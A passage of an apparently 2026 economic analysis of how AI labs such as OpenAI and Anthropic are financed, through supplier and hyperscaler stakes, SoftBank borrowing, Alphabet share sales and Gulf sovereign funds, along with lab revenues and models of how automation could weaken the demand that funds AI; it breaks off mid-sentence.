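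OpenAI has already had to raise less than it sought. It delayed its IPO until at least 2027 and tried to raise $30 billion or more privately at a $1.4 trillion valuation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. By late November it had raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion. The stake it first offered would still have brought in about $27 billion at that lower valuation, so the shortfall came mostly from finding fewer buyers. A fall in a lab's valuation can therefore understate the fall in its funding. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and at that rate $15 billion would last about four months.

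### Whose money buys the shares

Much of the money AI labs raise by selling shares comes from their suppliers. In OpenAI's March round, Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each, which left at most $12 billion for everyone else. Amazon will pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or develops artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Google, Microsoft and five chip companies bought the shares in Anthropic's $26 billion private sale. Amazon owns nearly 15 per cent of Anthropic and Google about 13 per cent, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

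Amazon and Google also pass money from retail, advertising and cloud services to the labs when they buy these shares. A deep fall in advertising could therefore reduce both Google's own investment and its purchases of lab shares. Since Anthropic's IPO, pension funds and ordinary savers can now buy its shares too, but much of this money depends on household saving, as it does with bonds.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, has bought shares largely with borrowed money. It paid $64.6 billion for about 13 per cent of OpenAI, and the last $10 billion, in October 2026, came from selling bonds, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). In the quarter to September it raised a record $56.5 billion, partly to refinance older loans. Of that, $39.9 billion came from bonds and loans, and the rest from deals backed by its investments, including its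 shares in the chip designer Arm.

SoftBank might have to put up more collateral or repay some of these loans early if the shares they are tied to fell sharply in value. A $10 billion loan is tied to the value of OpenAI's shares, and a $25 billion borrowing facility has similar terms tied to Arm's share price. SoftBank's debt was 15.9 per cent of the value of its investments at the end of September, and its policy is to stay below 25 per cent in normal times. If its debt stayed the same, a 36 per cent fall in the value of those investments would take it to that limit.

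Investors have become more cautious about SoftBank. By November, its shares had fallen by more than half from their June peak, according to ETV Bharat's *SoftBank Reports $7.1 Billion Quarterly Loss As AI Investment Concerns Weigh* (2026). The Standard's *SoftBank books US$7 billion quarterly loss on US data center hit* (2026) reports that the company's quarterly financing costs had more than doubled. SoftBank planned to invest only hundreds of millions of dollars in OpenAI's November round, according to TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*.

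### Alphabet's share sale

For years, Alphabet gave spare cash to its shareholders by buying back its own shares. It spent $62.2 billion on buybacks in 2024 and $45.7 billion in 2025, according to *Alphabet-Aktie nach milliardenschweren Aktienrückkäufen*, an article on the German site finanzen.net. In 2026 it stopped buying shares and began selling them, its first offering in 20 years. The plan could raise up to $84.75 billion:

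| Part of the plan | Amount ($bn) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | 18 |
| Preferred shares that pay a 6.25% dividend and later become ordinary shares | 16.75 |
| Private sale to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway | 10 |
| Gradual sales on the stock exchange | up to 40 |

Alphabet issued about $50 billion of shares in the second quarter, according to Dong Jing, and another $12.4 billion in the third. If Alphabet would otherwise have spent as much on buybacks as in 2025, switching from buying back shares to issuing them made about $108 billion available, more than half of its planned capital expenditure for the year.

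Alphabet can sell more shares, but it has already stopped its buybacks, so it cannot save another $46 billion a year that way. Each share sale also reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company, and they will probably object if AI does not raise profits enough to compensate.

### How oil income reaches AI

When a Gulf state sells oil, most of the income goes to its government, which spends much of it on salaries, subsidies and construction. The government can put any money left over into a sovereign wealth fund. The fund may promise money to an AI lab or a data-centre project and pay it over several years. It can also use returns on older investments, borrow, or bring in other investors, so its spending does not have to follow the oil price closely.

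MGX is the most prominent Gulf investor in frontier AI. The Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 set it up in 2024. MGX holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and invested in xAI before xAI merged with SpaceX. It co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Leading a round doesn't require supplying most of the money, and shortly before the Anthropic deal MGX was discussing investing only hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026).

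In July, MGX announced that it had raised $49 billion for an AI fund from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (The National, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, 2026). Only part of that is oil money, and MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year (Bu Shuqing, *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*). Some of its largest deals add little new computing power at first. In 2025, a group including MGX, BlackRock, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, but a purchase like this pays the previous owners for data centres that mostly exist already.

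Records of what the other funds have paid are patchy:

- **Mubadala** invested $12.9 billion in AI and digital businesses in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. A narrower count by the research firm Global SWF, which EnterpriseAM reports, puts its AI spending at $4.9 billion.
- **Qatar's QIA** invested $4 billion in AI and digital businesses that year and took part in a 2025 Anthropic round. Its chief executive said in January 2026 that it would become more selective about AI, according to Semafor's *AI dominates Gulf deals in Davos* (2026).
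- **Kuwait's KIA** invested about $9 billion in AI and digital businesses over five years, $3 billion of it in AI, according to The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait invests $9bn in AI and digital sectors*. Gulf News gives $6 billion for 2025 alone, which is hard to believe because the fund's investments of every kind came to $6.5 billion that year.
- **Saudi Arabia's PIF** backs Humain, an AI company that put $3 billion into xAI, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Humain has also arranged up to $1.2 billion for data centres in Saudi Arabia.

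Political pledges are much larger than these payments. In May 2025, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised to invest more than $2 trillion in the United States. *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets* (Martin, 2026) reports that Gulf funds invested $70 billion in the country that year, $29 billion of which went to PIF's purchase of the video-game company Electronic Arts. At that pace, the pledges would take almost 29 years to fulfil.

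### How much Gulf money matters

Gulf funds invested $102 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which about $30.6 billion went to technology, including AI, according to Eurasia Review's *The Gulf’s Two-Track Strategy*. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $515 billion on capital expenditure in the same period, so the Gulf funds' technology investment was about 6 per cent as large. The technology total may leave out MGX, which is not among the seven funds that Global SWF (2026) usually counts, and some data centres classed as infrastructure. Adding nine months of MGX's maximum planned spending would raise the percentage to about 7. But the total also includes technology unrelated to AI, so oil money is almost certainly a minor source of funding for the AI industry as a whole.

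Gulf money can still matter greatly to one lab when other investors hold back. TMTPost reported that UAE investors, including MGX, would probably be the largest contributors to OpenAI's November round, with several billion dollars. In October they had discussed investing up to $10 billion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the UAE might also supply computing capacity as part of the deal. If Gulf investors withdrew, hyperscalers could keep building, but OpenAI would find it harder to pay for the compute it has ordered.

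### When oil income falls

A government's break-even oil price is the price at which its budget balances. If the state keeps all the income from each barrel,

break-even price = (government spending − other revenue) / barrels sold

A government that needs $180 billion from oil and sells 2 billion barrels a year needs a price of $90 a barrel. If a war cuts the volume it sells by a quarter, it needs $120 a barrel.

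In 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated the break-even oil price at roughly $90 for Saudi Arabia, $80 for Kuwait, $50 for the UAE and $45 for Qatar. At the end of that year, analysts expected a glut. Goldman Sachs forecast that Brent crude, the main international benchmark, would average $56 in 2026, according to *Oil poised for sub-$60 territory in 2026 amid rising output* (Rahman, 2025). War with Iran then nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, and the IMF estimated that the region lost more than 10 million barrels a day of output.

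The war raised prices but kept some states from benefiting. The IMF expected Qatar's economy to shrink by 8.6 per cent in 2026 (EnterpriseAM, 2026), and Saudi Arabia's budget deficit reached a five-year high in the first quarter (Deloitte, 2026). Even so, Gulf funds invested a record $53.9 billion in the first half of the year (Semafor, *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year*, 2026).

Gulf oil exports have since recovered to about their 2025 average, and Brent was near $95 in early December. Goldman expects Brent to average $88 in 2027 and fall to $78 by December 2027, according to The Business Times' *Oil settles lower as recovering Middle East exports bolster surplus outlook*. If the 2025 break-even estimates still hold, Saudi Arabia would have a deficit by the end of 2027, while the UAE would have a surplus. Much of the Gulf's funding for frontier labs comes from Abu Dhabi, so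 that funding is more secure than regional averages suggest.

Saudi Arabia also has expensive projects at home, where PIF invested more than $199 billion between 2021 and 2025, or about $40 billion a year. When money is scarce, unfinished cities and factories compete with foreign technology companies for funding. Some of the domestic spending supports AI, since Humain's data centres need chips, but it does little for American labs.

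Earlier falls in oil prices did not stop Gulf funds from making large technology investments. Brent crude fell from about $115 in June 2014 to below $30 in January 2016, and the Saudi central bank's foreign assets shrank by about $200 billion in 2015 and 2016. Yet PIF put $3.5 billion into Uber in 2016 and then promised up to $45 billion to SoftBank's first Vision Fund, a technology investment fund. In 2020, Saudi Arabia moved $40 billion from its reserves to PIF, which bought shares in companies such as Boeing and Facebook after their prices had fallen. Kuwait, by contrast, nearly emptied the reserve fund that supports its budget, even though it had hundreds of billions of dollars in a separate fund for future generations.

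### What automation could do to oil income

If automation left many people poorer, they would drive and fly less and buy fewer goods that need transport. Even a small fall in oil demand can lower prices sharply. Goldman expects a surplus of 2 million barrels a day in 2027, about 2 per cent of world demand, to help push Brent's fair value from $90 to the high $70s, according to Business Today's *Goldman Sachs sees Brent easing to $78 by late 2027*. Producers could cut output to support the price, but then they would sell less oil.

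Data centres need a lot of energy, but little of it comes from oil. A data centre that used one gigawatt all year would need about 35,000 barrels a day if it ran entirely on oil-fired electricity. It would take about 90 such data centres to offset a 3 per cent fall in world oil demand, which is about 3.2 million barrels a day. Some of data centres' electricity comes from natural gas, so their growth should help a gas exporter like Qatar more than Saudi Arabia or Kuwait. Oil demand could still rise if AI made the economy grow fast enough to increase freight and travel, even with fewer people commuting.

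Gulf funds could also spend their savings. They manage more than $4 trillion, and their technology investment in 2026 is on course to reach about $41 billion, or 1 per cent of that. They could probably maintain this investment through several years of cheap oil by selling other assets. But they could not replace the hyperscalers' spending for long. Four of those companies may spend roughly $1 trillion in 2027, and at that rate $4 trillion would last four years, even if the funds could sell everything at its current value.

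Many of the Gulf funds' assets are hard to sell quickly, and a fall in AI shares would reduce the value of their technology holdings. But if AI succeeded and displaced workers, those holdings could rise in value even as oil income fell and households had less money. The funds might then have more to invest in AI.

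## Money from selling AI

The main counterargument is that AI may soon stop needing outside money. Advertising profits, loans and share sales pay for data centres today because AI doesn't yet earn enough. If AI sales grew fast enough, a fall in lending or household spending would affect AI investment much less.

### When AI could pay for itself

*An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better models bring in more revenue, the revenue buys more compute, and the compute makes better models possible.

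The loop can run without outside money once gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) covers the next round of investment. Let R be the industry's yearly revenue from AI, m the share left after running costs such as electricity and staff, and I its yearly investment. The condition is

m × R ≥ I

If revenue multiplies by a each year and investment by b, the industry reaches that point after t years:

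t = ln(I / (m × R)) / ln(a / b)

The research group Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, estimates that the generative AI market was earning nearly $200 billion a year in August 2026. Assuming 60 per cent of that is left after running costs, AI would bring in $120 billion a year towards investment of about $1 trillion. The 44 per cent growth in investment below is Wachter and Wachter's estimate for hyperscalers in 2027.

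| Yearly revenue growth | Yearly investment growth | Years until AI covers its investment | Revenue by then ($tn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200% (triples) | 44% | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 100% (doubles) | 44% | 6.5 | 17.5 |
| 100% (doubles) | 0% | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 0% | 5.2 | 1.7 |

If investment keeps growing by 44 per cent a year, AI revenue that doubles each year would have to reach more than half the size of today's US economy to cover it. Revenue is much more likely to cover investment if investment levels off, as several banks expect. Until revenue covers investment, other businesses and investors have to fill a gap of roughly $880 billion a year. The actual gap is somewhat smaller, because some AI investment earns money that the $200 billion figure leaves out, for example through better-targeted advertising.

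### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic is much closer than OpenAI to covering its costs. In the table, Anthropic's figures come from The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, and OpenAI's come from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0bn | $10.0bn |
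| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6bn | $10.9bn (adjusted) |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.09 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not fully comparable. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Some earlier reports gave OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion instead of about $50 billion because investors had tried to restate its sales by Anthropic's method, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*.

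Serving customers is already very profitable for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the compute used to serve them, up from 12 cents a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Partner fees and marketing took another 19 cents. Most of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

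Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but returned to a loss in the third after renting $5 billion of extra compute at short notice. Its net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year is a poor measure of the business. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, which arose because some investors held convertible notes that became more valuable as Anthropic did.

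Future compute bills will be harder to cover. Anthropic has committed to spend $69.8 billion on compute in the year to September 2027. If partner fees and marketing still take 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, it needs about $86 billion in revenue to cover that bill, before salaries. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and Sacra (2026), a research firm, estimates that the annualised figure had reached $80 billion by the end of October. Anthropic could therefore cover the coming year's bill even if its revenue grew far more slowly than it has recently. The commitments then rise to an average of about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030, which would require about $143 billion in revenue a year.

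Anthropic can avoid some of these payments if sales disappoint. From early 2027 it can cancel its SpaceX contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. But it must pay Google and Amazon a combined total of at least $224.5 billion over seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the compute.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter blamed much of the slowdown on the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that it was still at a very early stage of realising the technology's economic potential, and pointed to new business in cybersecurity and to ChatGPT advertising, which has reached $3 billion a year.

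The stall might not show in OpenAI's quarterly accounts. Annualised revenue of $50 billion is $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI could report a 25 per cent rise in the fourth quarter even if sales had not grown since September. Two months is too short a period to establish a trend, and Sacra's estimate suggests that Anthropic was still growing in October. OpenAI may be losing customers to a rival while total demand for AI keeps rising.

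A long stall would be serious because OpenAI has about $750 billion of compute commitments through the end of the decade, or nearly $190 billion a year if it spreads them over four years. The company says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. That would cover three years of losses at the third-quarter rate, but it would run out much sooner if compute bills rose and revenue did not.

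### Who pays for AI

About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, almost half of OpenAI's annualised revenue. These subscriptions depend on household incomes as directly as advertising does.

Anthropic relies more on businesses, many of which use its models to write software. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September. Customers who were already using its models a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Few companies would increase spending that much on a product they found useless, though some may still be experimenting.

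Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. That is an average of about $1.7 billion each. Anthropic has not named the five, and many of its customers can cut their spending at any time. If some of the five are start-ups that pay with investors' money, Anthropic's revenue depends on investors more than its accounts show.

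Some revenue also comes from rival AI developers, who pay for a model's answers and use them to train their own models, which is called distillation. Anthropic has tried to limit distillation but has not disclosed how much revenue it brings in, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). These sales may help competitors undercut Anthropic later.

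### How much of the money comes from investors

Many AI companies are one another's customers, suppliers and shareholders. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025) compares these circular deals with the dot-com boom, when suppliers and customers raised each other's share prices without creating real value. For example, OpenAI agreed to buy chips from AMD, and AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy 10 per cent of AMD for a penny a share, in effect a discount paid in shares. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it.

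The labs' accounts give a rough idea of how much money comes from outside these loops. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter and spent about $38 billion, so customers covered about 70 per cent of their costs, and investors or savings had to cover the rest. Circular investment can explain little of Anthropic's current spending, because its revenue almost matches its costs. OpenAI's revenue covers less than half of its costs.

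In August 2026, the Apollo economist Slok measured the same problem across the industry by comparing operating margins (operating profit as a share of revenue) at each stage of production. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that chip and equipment makers had a margin of 41 per cent, while companies that made models and applications had a margin of minus 59 per cent. Slok argues from these margins that investors, not customers, fund the boom's profits.

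His figures support a slightly weaker claim. At a margin of minus 59 per cent, a company spends $159 for every $100 it earns, so customers cover 63 per cent of its costs and investors cover the other $59. If all $159 went to suppliers with a 41 per cent margin, they would make $65 in profit. Without the investors' $59, almost all of that profit would disappear.

One lab's weak sales can hurt its suppliers. Oracle, for example, signed a $300 billion contract to provide OpenAI with compute and has nearly $130 billion of debt. If OpenAI's sales stayed flat, Oracle might have to repay its lenders without the income it had expected.

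### Paying for AI out of wages

Automation could greatly increase how much businesses pay for AI. Most companies spend far more on staff than on software, so an AI model that does an employee's work can cost much more than an ordinary program and still save money.

If AI does work that employers used to pay $1 trillion a year in wages for, and AI companies charge 20 cents for each dollar of wages replaced, the AI companies earn $200 billion a year. Employers save the other $800 billion, which they can keep as profit or pass on through lower prices, while the displaced workers have less to spend.

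The 20 cents is an illustration, and competition could reduce it. A lab with no rivals can charge almost as much as the replaced worker cost. Once several companies can do the same job, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price approaches the cost of running the model. Open models, which anyone with enough chips can run, push prices down further because a company selling access to one does not have to recover training costs.

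The table assumes that running the model costs 3 cents per dollar of wages replaced. If the lab charges 20 cents, it keeps 85 per cent of its revenue after paying that cost, the same share as Anthropic kept in the first half of 2026.

| Price per dollar of wages replaced | Revenue from $1tn of work ($bn) | Gross profit ($bn) | Work needed for $1tn of gross profit ($tn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 200 | 170 | 5.9 |
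| 10 cents | 100 | 70 | 14.3 |
| 6 cents | 60 | 30 | 33.3 |

If an open model pushed the price from 20 cents to 6, revenue would fall by 70 per cent and gross profit by 82 per cent. Earning $1 trillion of gross profit, about what the world now invests in AI each year, would then require AI to replace about twice as much paid work as all American employees do. AI could therefore displace many workers and still earn too little to fund its own growth.

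Labs can resist this pressure if their models are more reliable. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) calculates the cost of a finished task by multiplying the cost of one attempt by the expected number of attempts. By this formula, a model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries still costs 25 per cent less, although the paper argues that it is not cheaper. But someone has to notice the two failures, and a few minutes of an employee's time can easily cost more than the saving.

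Prices are already falling. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win customers. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model reduced the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5 without reducing its margins, because the new model is also cheaper to run. A shortage of compute may also be supporting those margins. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply, which gives it little reason to start a price war. That could change as the data centres under construction open.

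### How much revenue the spending requires

Storm collects three estimates of the revenue AI would need. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz calculated the revenue OpenAI would need to support $1.4 trillion of planned spending at its target profit margin. The consulting firm Bain estimated the revenue needed to pay for all the compute AI companies will require in 2030. JPMorgan calculated the revenue that would give investors a 10 per cent return on what the industry builds by 2030.

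| Estimate | Covers | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | OpenAI | $983 billion in 2030 |
| Bain | All AI companies | $2 trillion in 2030 |
| JPMorgan | All AI companies | $650 billion, indefinitely |

OpenAI would have to roughly double its revenue every year to reach Tunguz's figure. It may need less now, because its commitments through the end of the decade are about half the $1.4 trillion he assumed. Bain expected the industry to fall $800 billion short of its target. JPMorgan's requirement, just over three times the market's revenue in August, is the easiest to meet.

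Wachter and Wachter assume that the hyperscalers expect at least to break even, and ask how much more productive AI would have to become to justify their investment. In their model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. The companies invested $155 billion in 2022, and the paper assumes that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year. If that investment only replaced what wore out, the companies owned $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of capital.

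Let x be the factor by which productivity rises. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, the companies must replace the old capital that wears out in the first year, expand the stock to x times its old size, and then maintain the larger stock for three years:

total investment = 620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x)

The hyperscalers' actual and expected investment totals $2,452 billion, which gives x = 2.7. The AI sector's yearly output would then rise from $870 billion to about $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027. The starting figure is far above AI sales because the model treats all of the hyperscalers' capital as AI capital, including Amazon's warehouses. The increase of about $1.5 trillion is therefore more useful, and it is more than seven times what generative AI earned in August.

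This method measures what managers believe, and the paper acknowledges that they could be wrong. They may be caught up in a bubble, or each may be investing as if their own company will win a market that it will have to share. The result doesn't show that the revenue will arrive, because the method assumes the investment makes sense.

In the model, investment could also fall sharply even if the managers are right. A single jump in productivity justifies a single expansion, after which companies only need to replace equipment that wears out. Continued exponential growth would therefore need repeated jumps. The paper gives a 25 per cent chance that no further jump comes by 2030, in which case investment drops to $441 billion a year, about 60 per cent below the paper's estimate for 2027.

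### Whether revenue can catch up

Storm thinks AI revenue cannot catch up with spending. Reasoning models process far more text than earlier ones, so he argues that the cost of answering customers will rise faster than sales. Using figures derived from Microsoft's accounts, he reports that OpenAI spent more than $12.4 billion on answering users between early 2024 and September 2025, while its revenue was at least $6.8 billion. He also expects cheap Chinese models to start a price war.

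Storm's cost figures are less alarming than he suggests. He reports that a typical business query used about 100 times as many tokens (small pieces of text) in 2025 as in 2021, while the price of a token fell by 98 per cent from late 2022. Together, these changes only double the cost of a query. A company can afford that if the better answer is worth more than twice as much to the customer. Storm also counts about 4 million paying ChatGPT users, but 5 per cent of the 800 million weekly users he cites is 40 million.

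Anthropic's results contradict Storm's prediction about costs more directly. Its revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. Storm's doubts about OpenAI are better supported, because the company still loses more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue. The price war he expected has begun but has not yet stopped revenue from growing.

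Earlier forecasts also greatly underestimated Anthropic's revenue. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger and Kidd, 2025) reported that the company's main forecast for 2027 was $12 billion and its most optimistic was $34.5 billion. By November 2025 it was aiming for $15.2 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and by the third quarter its yearly pace had almost reached the 2028 target.

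Heninger and Kidd thought there was too little public data to tell whether revenue would catch up before the labs ran out of investors' money. They calculated that if the labs' fundraising kept growing at the same rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have raised more than 60 per cent of the money in American venture capital funds by July 2027, and more than all the world's wealth by 2033. Selling shares to the public has since given Anthropic access to far more money than venture capital could provide, but in the long term labs still cannot keep multiplying the amount they raise unless AI itself creates much of the new wealth.

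Revenue growth has slowed since the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to You and Bye. OpenAI's November figure and Sacra's October estimate for Anthropic add up to about $130 billion. At that pace, revenue would still double within a year. But in the first table above, revenue that doubles every year would cover the industry's investment by about 2030 only if investment stopped growing.

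## How automation could shrink the demand that funds AI

Until AI sales cover the industry's investment, the rest of the money depends on aggregate demand, the total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, governments and foreigners. Automation could reduce that spending even while making the economy more productive, because it moves income from workers to company owners, who tend to spend a smaller share of each extra dollar (their marginal propensity to consume).

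### If $1 trillion moved from wages to owners

Suppose AI lets American employers cut $1 trillion a year from wages, roughly 6 per cent of the total, and the money goes to the owners of companies, including AI companies. If workers would have spent 90 per cent of it and owners spend 30 per cent,

change in consumption = $1 trillion × (0.3 − 0.9) = −$600 billion

That is about 2.7 per cent of American household spending, not counting later effects. Shops and restaurants that lost sales would cut jobs too, so spending would fall further unless something replaced the lost spending.

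Investment could replace the lost consumer spending. Owners would save $700 billion of their gain, whereas workers would have saved only $100 billion, so saving would rise by $600 billion. If companies spent all of that on American data centres, builders and electricians would receive the money that shops had lost, and total spending would not fall. But this investment would have to be on top of current construction, which already supports today's demand. Goldman Sachs' forecasts imply that AI investment inside the United States will rise by about $270 billion in 2027, less than half of what this example requires.

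The investment also has to continue, because the wages are lost every year and one year of extra building makes up for only one year of them. If companies then cut investment back to its 2026 level, the $270 billion would disappear, but the wages would not return. Even a plateau in AI spending, which several banks expect, could not offset a second trillion dollars of lost wages.

Lower prices would help households more than they helped AI's funders. If competition forced companies to pass on the whole $1 trillion, the same goods would cost $1 trillion less. Workers would spend $900 billion less, so households as a group could still buy slightly more than before. But shops would take in less money and probably spend less on advertising, while the hyperscalers' debts and leases would stay fixed in dollars. Governments could also fill the gap with transfer payments to households, if they acted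 quickly enough.

### Why employers would automate anyway

An employer that replaces its workers with AI keeps all the savings on wages, but other companies lose most of the sales when those workers spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this problem with N identical firms in one sector, each of which decides once how much of its work to automate. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Connecting AI to the rest of the business gets harder with each task automated.

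Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products, while owners spend nothing there. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost pay through new jobs or government support. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

In the paper's example, a task costs a firm $100 in wages or $30 with AI. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their pay. Automating a task saves the firm $70, but it also lowers workers' income by $70 and so reduces the sector's sales by $35. If seven firms share sales equally, the automating firm loses only $5 of those sales and its rivals lose the other $30.

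Each firm automates until the cost of integrating one more task uses up its remaining gain. If k measures how quickly that cost rises, the share of work it automates is

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms decided together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss of sales and choose (s − ℓ) / k. The table uses the paper's value for k, which makes the integration cost rise by $1 for each percentage point of work automated.

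| Number of firms | Lost sales that each firm bears, per task it automates | Work automated | Gain in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | 35% | $6.13 |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52.5% | $4.59 |
| 7 | $5 | 65% | $1.63 |
| Very many | almost nothing | 70% | almost nothing |

More competitors make the problem worse because each one bears less of the damage it causes. With seven firms, owners lose nearly three quarters of the profit they could have gained by automating less, and more workers lose their jobs. An agreement to limit automation to 35 per cent would not last, since each firm would profit most by automating 65 per cent, whatever the others do.

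More productive AI doesn't solve the problem either. If AI produces more per task than a worker, each firm has a further reason to automate, because it can take customers from its rivals. When all firms do this, they automate more but none gains customers.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation fully corrects these incentives. With seven firms, the tax would be $30 per automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose. It would cut the saving from $70 to $40, and each firm would stop automating at 35 per cent. A universal basic income would add the same amount to sales however much a firm automated, so it would not change how much the firm chose to automate. A tax on profits would take the same percentage at every level of automation, so the most profitable level would stay the same. Retraining workers or giving them a share of profits would reduce excess automation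 but not end it.

In the same model, retraining would also solve the problem if displaced workers recovered all their lost pay, though past experience gives little reason to expect that. Basic income can keep households spending even if it does nothing to slow automation, so the finding on basic income matters less for AI's funding than it might seem.

The model counts income spent outside the sector as lost, even if that spending supports jobs elsewhere. It also leaves out how the AI company spends the $30 that a firm pays for AI, which might go to chips and data centres. In the basic version, firms produce as much as before, so the value of their sales falls only because prices fall.

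Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem would be larger in a model with several sectors, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. That is plausible, but such a model would also include spending and investment that their model omits. In a model with several periods, workers would have time to find new jobs. Their result is therefore good evidence that competing firms can automate too much, but much weaker evidence that total spending would collapse.

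### A viral scenario and a stress test

The popular version of this argument appeared in February 2026, when Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a fictional memo dated June 2028. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah (Brady, 2026). In the memo, AI has succeeded, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Companies lay off office workers, who then spend less, and companies with weaker sales buy more AI to cut costs. *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes the memo's description of this as a loop "with no natural brake".

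Citrini's preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, described the memo as a scenario, not a prediction. The memo still alarmed investors, and the Dow Jones index fell by 1.7 per cent the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

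In the memo's scenario, the damage also spreads through private credit. Investment firms had lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. AI agents take over customer service and the software company Zendesk defaults on a $5 billion loan, according to a Korean translation, Kwon's *[전문] 시트리니 리서치의 '2028 글로벌 인텔리전스 위기' 보고서 ③*. Similar losses then reach life insurers that hold household savings, including Apollo's insurer, Athene. Losses on companies that AI harmed could therefore leave Apollo with less to lend for AI chips.

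A March 2026 paper turned a similar story into equations. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, calls it a stress test, meaning a study of what could happen under severe assumptions. It follows the labour share, which is the part of national income paid to workers:

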